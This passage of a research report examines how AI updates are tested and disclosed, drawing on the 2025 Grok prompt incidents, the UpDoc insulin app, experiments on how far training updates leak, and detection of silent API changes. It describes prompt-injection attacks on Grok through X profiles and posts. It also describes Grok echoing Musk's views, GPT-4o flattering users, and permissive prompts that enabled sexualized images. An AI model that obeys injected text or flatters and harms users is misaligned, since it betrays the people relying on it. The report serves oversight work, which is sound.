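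The shift was uneven. According to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), answers to about a third of the questions had moved left by July 11. Most of these questions concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination, while the rightward movement was strongest on government and the economy. That leaves at most about half a dozen of the 41 questions whose answers did not move.

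This is good evidence that a few sentences can change Grok's answers on many subjects at once. xAI didn't mention taxes or the size of government in its instructions, or ask for more left-wing answers on abortion. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, but chance is a poor explanation for a swing to the left and back within days. A developer could have tested such an edit by running the same 41 questions before releasing it.

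The comparison with the unprompted version also suggests that much of the political slant came from xAI's instructions, not the model's training. But a model can give neutral answers by default and still be unusually easy to push toward an extreme. Bicking's objection was about how easily the model could be pushed, which a survey of political opinions doesn't measure.

The test is even weaker evidence about the Hitler posts. It used the prompts xAI was known to have used, but the line about offending the politically correct was missing from the public history. It also consisted of survey questions asked one at a time, whereas the July 8 failure depended partly on hostile threads. A version of Grok that gave moderate answers to all 41 questions could still have joined in when people on X began mocking Jewish names.

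xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, between the July 8 and July 11 prompt versions, which complicates comparing them. Running every prompt on one model isolates the effect of the prompts but may not reproduce what users saw. Switching models on July 9 reproduces the product, but a change in behavior could then come from the prompt or the model. Neither method can establish who ordered an edit or why.

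We have only hints about that. WUSF (2025), introducing a radio interview with the Times reporter Kate Conger, says Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns. If xAI made the change overnight, it can't have had much time to check what else the change affected.

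### Grok 4 and the July 15 fixes

Musk introduced Grok 4 late on July 9, the day after xAI had disabled the bot. Within days, users found two new faults.

Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. When someone asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts and cited his position in its reasoning. Willison and others reproduced this. It also happened with questions about abortion and immigration, but not with harmless ones such as which mango is best. According to The Decoder, asking who one should support, instead of who Grok supports, produced a more detailed answer drawn from a range of sources.

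The official prompt did not direct Grok 4 to consult Musk. Willison's explanation, which xAI later largely confirmed, was that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his views as a guide to its own. Someone who read only the published prompt would not have predicted this. The prompt directed Grok to consult sources representing all parties, but on these questions it often searched for Musk's posts.

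The second fault appeared when users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had deleted the instructions behind the July 8 posts, but jokes and news about those posts were still online, and the new model treated them as information about itself. A rollback doesn't remove what the faulty version has already put on the web, so any chatbot that searches the web can still find it.

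xAI dealt with both faults by adding sentences to the prompt. Willison (2025) copied the new lines from GitHub. Grok was to base its responses on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about its own identity, it was to assume that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked" to that instruction, so perhaps the first version hadn't worked reliably.

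This was a reasonable emergency repair, though xAI admitted that it was only temporary for the Musk searches. In a comment added to a prompt around July 13, the company wrote that consulting its owner's public remarks was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The searches came from the model's own behavior, so xAI had to rely on the prompt to curb them until that fix was ready.

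These faults also raise doubts about xAI's testing of new models. The company said it tested each one for truthfulness and behavior before connecting it to @grok. "What is your surname?" and "What do you think?" are very simple test questions. Either the version that people used outside the @grok bot received less testing, or the tests didn't include such questions. A system card might have shown at the time which was true, but xAI launched Grok 4 without one.

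### Prompt incidents after July 2025

xAI did not publish everything in its GitHub collection. Grok's website later exposed the prompts for a range of characters that users could talk to, including a therapist and a romantic anime girl, as 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. One character's instructions explicitly directed it to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Unlike the July block, this was presumably what xAI wanted the character to say. An accurate public copy would have let people object to it, and a check for accidental changes would have passed it.

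In a December 2025 framework document on severe risks, xAI (2025) said it measured its models' tendencies toward deception and sycophancy. It gave Grok's availability as an example of evaluating real-world use and reducing risks in real time. Public use does reveal faults that laboratory tests miss, but in July it also meant that people on X saw the faulty version before xAI understood the fault.

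In the most serious later case, around the turn of the year, people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok also generated 23,000 sexualized images that appear to depict children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, and that if "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" sometimes did something unexpected, xAI would fix the bug at once.

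This time the relevant instructions had been public for about two months. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* quoted the safety rules from xAI's GitHub collection. The rules prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create or distribute child sexual abuse material. When users asked for images of young women, the rules told Grok to "assume good intent" and avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence.

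As with the "politically incorrect" line in July, xAI gave Grok a condition to apply and an instruction that made the condition easier to satisfy. A prohibition that depends on clear intent does little if the model must first presume that the intent is good. We can't tell how much of the damage came from this wording and how much from the image model or weak filters. We could test the wording's effect by sending the same requests with and without the presumption of good intent and counting the refusals.

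Asato, a British lawmaker, has since sued xAI, and her lawyers cite as evidence the prompt's instruction that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). They also allege that xAI had weakened earlier safety filters, which would make the code around the prompt part of the cause. The same prompts told Grok not to help users who were clearly trying to commit crimes, GDN Online reports. Regulators have opened investigations, and in November 2026 two state attorneys general sued over the design choices behind Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

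For one product, the programming assistant Grok Build, xAI has published the full code as well as the prompt. It released the code in July 2026, after users discovered that the tool could upload entire directories from their computers. Willison found the main system prompt alongside the surrounding code, so a reader could trace how the software assembles its instructions and more easily find an accidental addition like the one in July 2025. But xAI released the code without its history, so readers could not see what had changed over time. Grok Build is also a separate product from the bot on X.

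The following month, Grok posted obscene accusations about Musk after users exploited the text of their own X profiles, IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). This was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads as information. Users could change what Grok read by editing their profiles, so the attack didn't require a faulty update from xAI or an edit to a prompt file.

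xAI had known of a closely related weakness since at least December 2024, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, and that attackers could plant instructions aimed at particular people. Rehberger spent several weeks answering questions about his reports, but xAI closed them all as "Informational". In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer showed that a public post could also influence Grok's answers. Grok found the post while searching and answered a nonsense word with a haiku advertising an AI tool. Willison, who described both demonstrations, called X one of the most hostile environments imaginable for this kind of attack.

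## A medical language-model device with an authorized change plan

UpDoc is a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients can tell it whatever they like, as people do with Grok, but a clinician sets the rules for calculating their doses. FDA (2025) cleared the software on December 23, 2025, under number K253281, and authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with it.

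The maker, UpDoc Inc., announced the clearance on June 25, 2026. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company described UpDoc as the first software medical device to use patient-facing large language models.

### From a conversation to an insulin dose

The clinician first enters a treatment plan in a web portal. The plan covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about worrying symptoms. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by entering them in the app or by talking or chatting with the "UpDoc Agent". A glucose meter can also send its readings directly.

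According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, the language model probably turns the conversation into structured entries (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). A separate program, the Clinical Service, would then apply the clinician's rules to those entries. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same entries always produce the same dose.

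Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin a day, has a glucose target of 80 to 130 mg/dL, and has a plan that averages the last three morning readings. Readings of 120, 115 and 140 average 125, so the dose stays the same. If the average were above 130, the plan would raise the dose, but UpDoc's default safeguard limits each adjustment to 20%, or 4 units here, unless the clinician sets another limit. UpDoc can raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but can lower it daily. Repeated decreases trigger a clinician review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

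The language model can still affect the dose by recording a fact incorrectly. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records "one fifty", the average becomes 137 and the Clinical Service follows its rules and raises the dose. Symptoms are harder to record correctly, because a patient may say "I felt a bit off this morning" and the software has to decide whether to record a symptom. Innolitics described the main safety question as "Will the model extract and route the right facts?"

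### What the plan allows

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers to six categories of change but lists only five. UpDoc's summary, published with the clearance letter, also lists five and sets a limit on most of them.

| Category | Examples | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings and clinical definitions | Target glucose range, number of readings averaged, maximum dose a clinician can enter, what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar | Clinical decision logic stays the same |
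| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, dosing ranges updated to match clinical guidelines | Covers only supported insulins and their configuration tables |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals, sliding scales | Stays within the cleared dosing logic |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, new layouts, different icons | Safety-critical tasks stay the same |
| Data input | A new glucose monitor, Apple HealthKit, voice commands | Required data types and quality stay the same |

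Most of the tests described in the public documents apply across categories of change. Every change must pass 100% of the automated tests, which check individual pieces of code, how they work together, and whether existing functions still work. Clinical experts review the change, engineers check compatibility, and the company tests it with users where the risk calls for it. For new data sources, imported values must also match manually entered ones exactly, with no unit conversion errors.

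Any change, whatever its category, must preserve the device's intended use, deterministic dosing logic, core clinical decisions, accuracy, and response times. It can launch only if it meets the test thresholds that UpDoc set in advance. UpDoc must then explain the change to patients and clinicians in app and portal summaries and in updated instructions.

Some of the permitted changes can alter a patient's dose. Suppose UpDoc averages five readings by default instead of three, and the patient's two earlier readings were 145 and 150. The average rises from 125 to 134, which is above the target, so the patient gets more insulin even though the dosing rule hasn't changed. Adding a sliding scale, which ties the dose to the current glucose reading, is a larger change. Whether that leaves "core clinical decision-making" unaltered depends on how broadly one defines the core.

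UpDoc can at least find out exactly what such a change does by running the old and new software on the same stored readings and listing every dose that differs. Any difference outside the intended group of patients is leakage, and an engineer can trace it to a line of code.

### Prompts and model versions are absent from the public record

Neither FDA's decision summary nor UpDoc's summary mentions a language model, a prompt, a model version or the replacement of a model. The closest references in either document are to the "Conversation Service" and the voice and chat interfaces. UpDoc promises to state its software version in the labeling, but that needn't identify the model behind the agent.

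Innolitics cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc used several language models, including GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud service and Google's MedLM. The report came out almost two years before the clearance, so the cleared version may use different models.

FDA's database classifies UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator, so officials may see the language model as just another way to enter data. Innolitics was unsure in June whether UpDoc's announcement referred to this clearance or a newer one, but by August it was citing K253281 as a cleared language-model device.

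None of the five categories clearly covers a new model or a rewritten prompt. UpDoc could argue that a new model is an alternative way of entering the same data, since that category includes voice commands. But if the exact-match requirement applied to speech, it would be very hard for a language model to meet. If testers found no errors in 1,000 spoken reports, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a patient who reported once a day could expect about one error a year.

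The more natural reading is that model and prompt changes fall outside the plan. Such changes wouldn't automatically require a new application. UpDoc would first decide, under its ordinary change control, whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA publishes only summaries of these plans, so the confidential version may address the model explicitly.

The clinical evidence doesn't show how much a new model would matter. UpDoc did no clinical testing for this clearance, relying instead on software, cybersecurity and usability tests and on the device's similarity to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients operate by keypad. A randomized trial at Stanford had tested a voice-based system for managing insulin, but it ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4.

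### A locked core and a narrow purpose

UpDoc's change envelope is workable because the language model is separate from the dose calculation. If a new model flattered users as the April 2025 GPT-4o did, the Clinical Service would still calculate the same doses from the same entries, and the plan's dosing tests would not have to measure tone.

Even with this protection, if a patient said they planned to stop taking insulin and the agent congratulated them, the patient might not take the correct dose, although it would still be on the screen. UpDoc's summary says that all of its safety instructions follow the clinician's plan, but it does not describe a test of whether the agent could undermine those instructions in conversation.

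OpenAI and xAI had no separate calculation to rely on, because the conversation was the product. When OpenAI's training changes made ChatGPT flatter people, the flattering reply was also the final decision about what to tell them. Grok's replies were likewise final when xAI's code added eleven old instructions to its prompt. Both companies could have kept some things constant, such as the wording of a prompt, but that would not have kept the replies constant.

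UpDoc's narrow purpose makes the separation possible. It serves adults with type 2 diabetes who have a prescription, and the clinician's plan determines the correct dose for each set of entries, so a 100% pass rate makes sense. It is also fairly easy to recognize a change that goes too far, such as one that lets the app diagnose an illness or choose a new drug. By contrast, ChatGPT's users asked about business plans and quitting medication, and OpenAI had never declared either subject outside ChatGPT's purpose.

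A narrow device can also stop when it reaches the limits of its rules. UpDoc then locks and sends the patient to a clinician, but a general chatbot that stopped in every unfamiliar situation would be of little use.

Digital Health Insights reports that the Nixon Law Group thinks UpDoc may provide a "regulatory blueprint for clinical AI". Other developers could copy the design where they can write the important decision as rules, but it is much less useful for a device whose main value is open-ended advice.

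### FDA's questions about devices without a locked core

On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI devices, including ones that rely much more on the language model. FDA asks 26 questions in the paper and resolves none of them. The agency states on its page for the paper that the document is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and that it doesn't address whether FDA already has the legal power to do what it discusses.

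The paper is much more explicit about language models than the UpDoc record is. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of the paper, reports that FDA recognizes a device may change through its model, prompts, search methods, safety filters or the code that connects them. This list includes all three update channels.

FDA is considering controls for such changes that range from only having the manufacturer document a change in its own quality system to requiring FDA's authorization first, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). PCCPs are one option in between, but FDA acknowledges that they may not suit generative AI, because manufacturers may find it difficult to specify changes fully in advance.

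It suggests specifying the tests more firmly than the changes. Before release, the manufacturer would test the complete device on a set of skills. After changing the model or a prompt, it would repeat those tests and compare the results with the original ones. This approach is more promising than one the FDA stressed in late 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency called for plans that define the ranges within which a model's parameters may shift. If "parameters" means a language model's weights, a permitted range would reveal very little about how the model talks to patients.

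The proposed tests cover some of what OpenAI missed in April 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas. One includes "resistance to over-reassurance", and another covers emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift outside the device's purpose. Refusing too often also counts as a failure, so a manufacturer couldn't pass by making the device useless.

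### When the vendor changes the model

Many device makers will rent a language model from another company, which may update it without their involvement. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA would hold the manufacturer responsible for the finished device, and Question 24 in its paper asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to a vendor's changes, including through contracts and technical controls.

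A contract can require the vendor to keep a particular version available and announce any change. But an announcement might not be enough. A device maker that read OpenAI's note on the April 2025 update would not have learned about the new reward signal.

FDA also asks about voluntary master files, in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could cite in their applications. These files might include the model's known failures and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Submitting one wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

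Innolitics has proposed repeating a test of the device every night as a technical control. This should expose a large change quickly and a small one more slowly. Suppose the device normally fails 1% of 500 test conversations, or about five a night. If an update doubled the failure rate, the manufacturer would expect about ten, but even without an update, chance would produce ten or more about once a month. Over a week, the total would be about 70 instead of 35, which is much harder to attribute to chance, but patients would be using the changed model in the meantime.

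### Responses to the paper

By November 2026, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that respondents included patients, health-care providers and device makers.

One of the larger disagreements is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics favors this approach, arguing that a pre-release study examines only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics sells services to such companies, but it is right that a single study can't cover later versions. The approach would work badly if monitoring relied on user ratings, which rewarded GPT-4o's flattery. FDA suggests having independent clinicians review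 samples of real conversations, which is better suited to finding faults that patients like.

Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, doubted in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that FDA would make the trade in practice, since it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. Lenz also pointed out that current rules require new tests when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without a design change. A PCCP could help by scheduling tests in advance.

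The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA to test specific tasks under a defined intended use and to avoid broad judgments of "competency". That would bring other devices closer to UpDoc, but it depends on being able to define a good result for each task. Lenz objected that FDA hadn't explained how manufacturers should derive their acceptance criteria, and thought it should arguably have done so before discussing how to assess risk. UpDoc can take the correct dose from a clinician's plan, but the maker of a device that gives open-ended advice would first have to decide, for example, how much reassurance is too much.

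## An experiment on whether updates stay inside a declared scope

UpDoc can list every dose that a software change alters because an ordinary program calculates the doses. A language model's developer can't make such a list and has to estimate side effects by sampling. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) developed a way to do that and measured how far ordinary training updates spread beyond their intended subjects. Most spread far, although a change to the training kept many of them within those subjects.

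### Declaring a region in advance

Before training an update, the developer declares a region of inputs, *E*, where it expects the model's decisions to change, such as medical questions. The developer then publishes a hash of the definition, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Usama and Qadir call *E* a declared change envelope. It supplies the part of a PCCP's change envelope that limits where a change may act.

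After training, the developer sends the same inputs to the old and new models and counts the decisions that differ. A decision is any output that one can compare without knowing the right answer, such as the option a model picks in a multiple-choice question. Four quantities describe the result:

- *m*, the envelope mass, is the share of all inputs that fall inside *E*.
- λ_in is the share of decisions inside *E* that change.
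- λ, the leakage, is the share of decisions outside *E* that change.
- φ is the share of all decisions that change.

A fraction *m* of the inputs lies inside *E*, and λ_in of those decisions change, which contributes *m*·λ_in to the total. The remaining fraction, 1 − *m*, lies outside, and λ of those change. Adding the two gives

φ = *m*·λ_in + (1 − *m*)·λ.

A developer could cheat by declaring that *E* covers everything, which makes leakage zero by definition, so it has to report *m* alongside λ. It could also wait until after training and define *E* to include whatever had changed, but the published hash prevents this.

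### Why a cap on total change doesn't work

One of the experiment's updates shows the problem with capping φ without declaring a region, though that would be simpler. The policy update, as Usama and Qadir call it, taught Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to file science and technology news under business, as a company might after reorganizing its categories. The declared region was news classification, which made up 8.9% of the inputs, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there.

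Even with no leakage, φ would have been 0.089 × 0.237, or about 2.1%. A 2% cap on φ would therefore reject a perfectly contained update. A 3% cap would accept it, but would also accept a useless update that changed nothing in news classification and 3.3% of decisions everywhere else. Capping λ avoids this because it doesn't limit the size of the intended change.

The policy update spread well beyond its declared scope. Its leakage was 21.8%, which put φ at about 22%, and roughly nine in ten of the changed decisions were unrelated to classifying news.

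### The certification test

The test estimates λ from a sample and issues a certificate if leakage is very likely below a tolerance, such as 5%. It works as follows:

1. The developer publishes the hash of *E* and trains the update.
2. It runs the new model in the background on real traffic, while users still get the old model's answers.
3. It sets aside the inputs inside *E*. For each of the others, it records only whether the two models' decisions differ.
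4. After each batch, it recalculates an upper limit on λ. Once the limit falls to the tolerance, it can stop and issue the certificate.

The test doesn't require anyone to mark answers as right or wrong, but it does need enough inputs to rule out luck. If true leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing 149 unchanged decisions in a row would be just under 5%, so no valid test with a 5% error rate could certify a 2% tolerance with far fewer inputs. Usama and Qadir's main test needs 451 inputs when no decisions change, and a variant that fixes the tolerance in advance needs 172. If true leakage is 1%, the main test typically needs about 2,300.

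The main test needs extra inputs, but it can certify any tolerance, not just one chosen beforehand. Both tests let the developer check the results as often as it likes. With an ordinary statistical limit, frequent checking gives a bad update many chances to pass by luck. In simulations where leakage was exactly 2%, an ordinary limit rechecked every five inputs wrongly certified 33% of updates instead of the intended 5%. The main test wrongly certified 0.05% and the variant 3.3%.

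### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir assembled 34,136 multiple-choice and classification queries from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. They used six open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and made four main kinds of update: medical training, legal training, the policy update, and edits to individual facts. Most of the updates used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. Others retrained every weight, used preference or reinforcement learning, or edited stored facts directly. They compared 256 variants in total.

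The medical, legal and policy updates made with LoRA kept only about 7 to 36% of their changed decisions inside the declared region. A model's answers can also change with how the server groups its requests, but this noise affected less than 1% of decisions on the two main models, while these updates leaked between 8 and 33%.

Accuracy scores mostly did not show this. The medical update to Qwen2.5-7B changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine. Most of those changes turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, but they nearly canceled out, so accuracy outside medicine rose by only 1.1 percentage points.

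The policy update leaked outside its declared region because the model partly learned to prefer option C to option D. In the training examples, business was always C and science and technology was always D. More than four-fifths of the decisions the update changed outside the region moved to C. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, leakage fell to 7.9%, still about ten times the noise.

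Developers may not be able to foresee such effects from their description of an update. When the researchers had a model judge how well each input matched the description, its scores predicted changes outside the region about as well as guessing. A short pilot run of the same training predicted them well in seven of eight cases. A PCCP author who wants to list an update's likely side effects may therefore need to do a short pilot run first, instead of reasoning from the update's purpose.

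### Training the new model to match the old one elsewhere

Anchoring worked best. During training, the developer also gives the model ordinary prompts in the same format as its real traffic and penalizes it for departing from the old model's answers. This method doesn't require correct answers either.

Anchoring cut the policy update's leakage from 21.8% to 1.6% while keeping the intended change. None of the ordinary LoRA updates qualified for a certificate, even at 5%. With anchoring, the medical, legal and policy updates on both main models qualified after 200 to 1,750 inputs, and new training runs passed again on queries the researchers had held back.

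Simpler remedies were inadequate for the policy update. Training more gently still left at least 12% leakage on Qwen2.5-7B, and shrinking the finished update to a quarter of its size reduced leakage to 4.4% but lost more than half of the intended change. Anchoring also lost part of a small medical gain on Qwen2.5-7B, and on Mistral-7B it usually didn't reduce leakage enough for a certificate.

A certificate also describes only average leakage. One set of factual edits, made with anchoring, leaked 5.3% overall but changed 89% of the answers to closely related questions about other subjects. Usama and Qadir recommend certifying any important group of inputs separately. They also warn that "certified" doesn't mean "safe", because the test doesn't check whether the changes inside *E* are good.

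### Why no update passed on open-ended chat

Chatbots mostly write paragraphs, so the researchers also tested the models on 2,000 opening messages from real conversations. Each model wrote a reply of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and another language model judged whether the new reply matched the old one in substance.

| Change to the original model | Qwen2.5-7B: replies with different substance | Llama-3.1-8B: replies with different substance |
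|---|---|---|
| None, but requests grouped differently | 21.4% | 11.4% |
| Tiny random change to the weights | 23.2% | 27.6% |
| Medical update | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| Medical update with anchoring | 24.3% | 31.9% |
| Policy update | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| Policy update with anchoring | 23.3% | 27.6% |

The most important row is the first, where nobody had changed the model, yet 11 to 21% of its replies differed in substance. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping slightly affects how the computer rounds numbers. When two possible next words are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and that word affects everything it writes afterward.

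No update could be certified at 5% or even 10%, and neither could the unchanged model. Ordinary updates clearly caused more change than noise did, so the comparison can detect large effects but can't rule out small ones. The figures also depend on the judge, whose error rate the researchers didn't measure against human readers.

Usama and Qadir suggest using servers whose results don't depend on how requests are grouped. That would remove the variation in the first row but probably not in the second, because the model with tiny random weight changes already ran with the same request grouping as the original. Any training changes the weights slightly, and tiny random changes alone altered about a quarter of the replies.

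Their suggestion of reducing each reply to a decision looks more promising, because two replies can differ in every sentence and still reflect the same decision on whether to help. They tried something similar with 720 unsafe requests, recording only whether the model refused. Regrouping changed 0.3 to 1.0% of those decisions, and the medical update changed 1.4 to 2.1%.

### What carries over to the 2025 updates

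The method as it stands doesn't fit the April GPT-4o update. A new default personality applies to every conversation, so an accurate declaration would make *E* cover all inputs, and leakage would be zero by definition. Declaring the scope as "tone" wouldn't narrow *E*, because tone describes the replies, not the inputs.

OpenAI could have used the method without declaring a region, by testing only decisions that a personality update should not change, such as whether the model endorses a user's plan to stop taking medication. Every changed decision would then count as leakage. Suppose the old model endorsed such plans in 5% of test conversations and the new one in 30%. At least 25% of the decisions would have changed, far above a 5% tolerance.

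OpenAI would have had to test those conversations as a separate group. If they made up one in a thousand, the same change would add only 0.025% to leakage across all traffic. OpenAI would also have had to identify the decision as something to test, and in April 2025 it had no release test for sycophancy. The statistics help only if the developer already knows what should stay the same.

Usama and Qadir also trained their models differently. They rewarded right answers or specified ones and, unlike OpenAI, didn't use ratings from users. Each of their updates had a single task and at most a few thousand examples. They don't claim that their results cover large post-training runs that combine many tasks, so anchoring might work less well on something like the April update.

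The Grok incidents are harder to compare with the experiment, because every update it tested changed a model's weights and none edited a system prompt. The definitions still apply, since λ compares two sets of decisions regardless of how the second set arose. A company could declare *E* before writing a prompt edit, then run the same queries with the old and new wording. But we don't know how much prompt edits typically leak. Anchoring also has no direct equivalent for them because there is no training to adjust, so an engineer would have to reword the edit and test again.

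Because rewording is easy, a team might test 20 versions on the same queries, and one may pass by luck. Usama and Qadir divide the permitted error rate among their candidates, so a 5% rate split across 20 versions would allow each 0.25%. Even so, testing each version on a few hundred queries would delay an urgent edit much less than a full model review would.

If xAI had defined *E* as questions about South Africa, such a test would have counted the May edit's replies to posts about baseball and HBO as leakage. The February edit might have passed, because it took effect where its author intended. To catch some of the July replies, xAI would also have had to test hateful threads as a separate group.

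In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) describe a design that suits a prompt edit with no declared region. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 imaginary book reviews with its normal system prompt, 3,000 more after adding a line that called it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and another 3,000 with a cheerful version. They then scored each review's sentiment and compared the distributions. A developer could do the same with a score for flattery. Comparing distributions accounts for replies that vary from run to run, but it can miss changes that cancel out, such as more flattery for some users and less for others.

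### Detecting updates from outside

All of these tests need both versions, which usually only the developer has. Outsiders first have to discover that something has changed. Some companies' APIs make this easier by returning log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and checked whether the average log probabilities had shifted. On small open models, this could detect a single step of additional training. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while an earlier method that compares longer replies would cost $146.

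The researchers tracked 189 model endpoints from ten providers, some for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. One was in an xAI model and none were in OpenAI's. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the original. The researchers had no independent record to check the suspected changes against, and the providers they contacted either did not reply or would not give details.

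Log probabilities were available from only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's replies. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply, so that a tiny change to the model alters how often each appears. Such prompts were easy to find for most of the models tested, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones.

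Checking near-tied decisions is a sensitive way to detect an update's effects but a poor way to measure harm. In Usama and Qadir's experiment, the medical and legal updates changed 50 to 60% of near-tied decisions outside their declared regions and well under 1% of the most confident ones. Such a check would flag a harmless update as readily as a dangerous one, and it wouldn't show what had changed.

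Both papers cite the 2025 Grok incidents as a reason to monitor models, but their methods probably would not have caught them, because they query the APIs sold to programmers and the edits affected the prompts behind Grok's consumer products. By xAI's account, the July fault affected only the bot on X.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found the same gap in what companies disclose. None of the nine model developers they examined, including OpenAI and xAI, offered a way to confirm that the model a customer reaches is the one described in the published safety tests. Of the seven with both an API and a chatbot, none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.

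This is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for action after an update. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a measurable drift in behavior would require new documentation. Any edit to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the software that routes requests would require a logged disclosure within a fixed time, even if nobody had detected an effect. This last rule covers the two update channels that model reviews tend to miss. It would have put the February Grok instruction on record without relying on a curious user, but it only requires disclosure and would not stop an edit from launching. The May edit was live for about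 half a day at most, so the disclosure could easily have come after the damage.

### Gates run by the customer

A business that builds on someone else's model can set up its own launch gate. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest writing down what the product requires, testing each kind of risk separately, and rejecting any new model version that falls short on any of them. A company that generates database code might require 95% of it to pass its tests, every data file to have the correct format, and no security violations. It would then reject a version that failed one of these requirements, even if the version's average score was higher.

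The researchers tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and authentication tasks mostly kept working from one version to the next, while tasks that required strictly formatted data often broke. One function that Claude Sonnet 4 had written correctly failed a test the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the servers, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the failure could have been chance. They acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many repetitions are enough.

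A customer can refuse an update only if the old version is still available. A device maker that rents a model version identified by its release date can keep using it while testing the next one, at least until the vendor retires it. People using ChatGPT in April 2025 or reading Grok's replies on X got whichever version the company was running that day.

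## Whether the rules in force by late 2026 would have caught these updates

When OpenAI and xAI released the 2025 updates, only one of the rules considered here was in force: the EU's Digital Services Act, which had applied to X since August 2023. The others took effect later:

- The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.
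- California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
- The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, after an amendment that The National Law Review described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

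So for most of these rules we can only ask what would happen if a company released the same updates once they applied.

| Rule | New post-training | Prompt or code edit | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Depends on what "substantially modified" means | Probably not | Catastrophic risk only |
| AI Act on substantial modification | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Yes, on the same conditions | Health, safety and rights, but only for high-risk systems |
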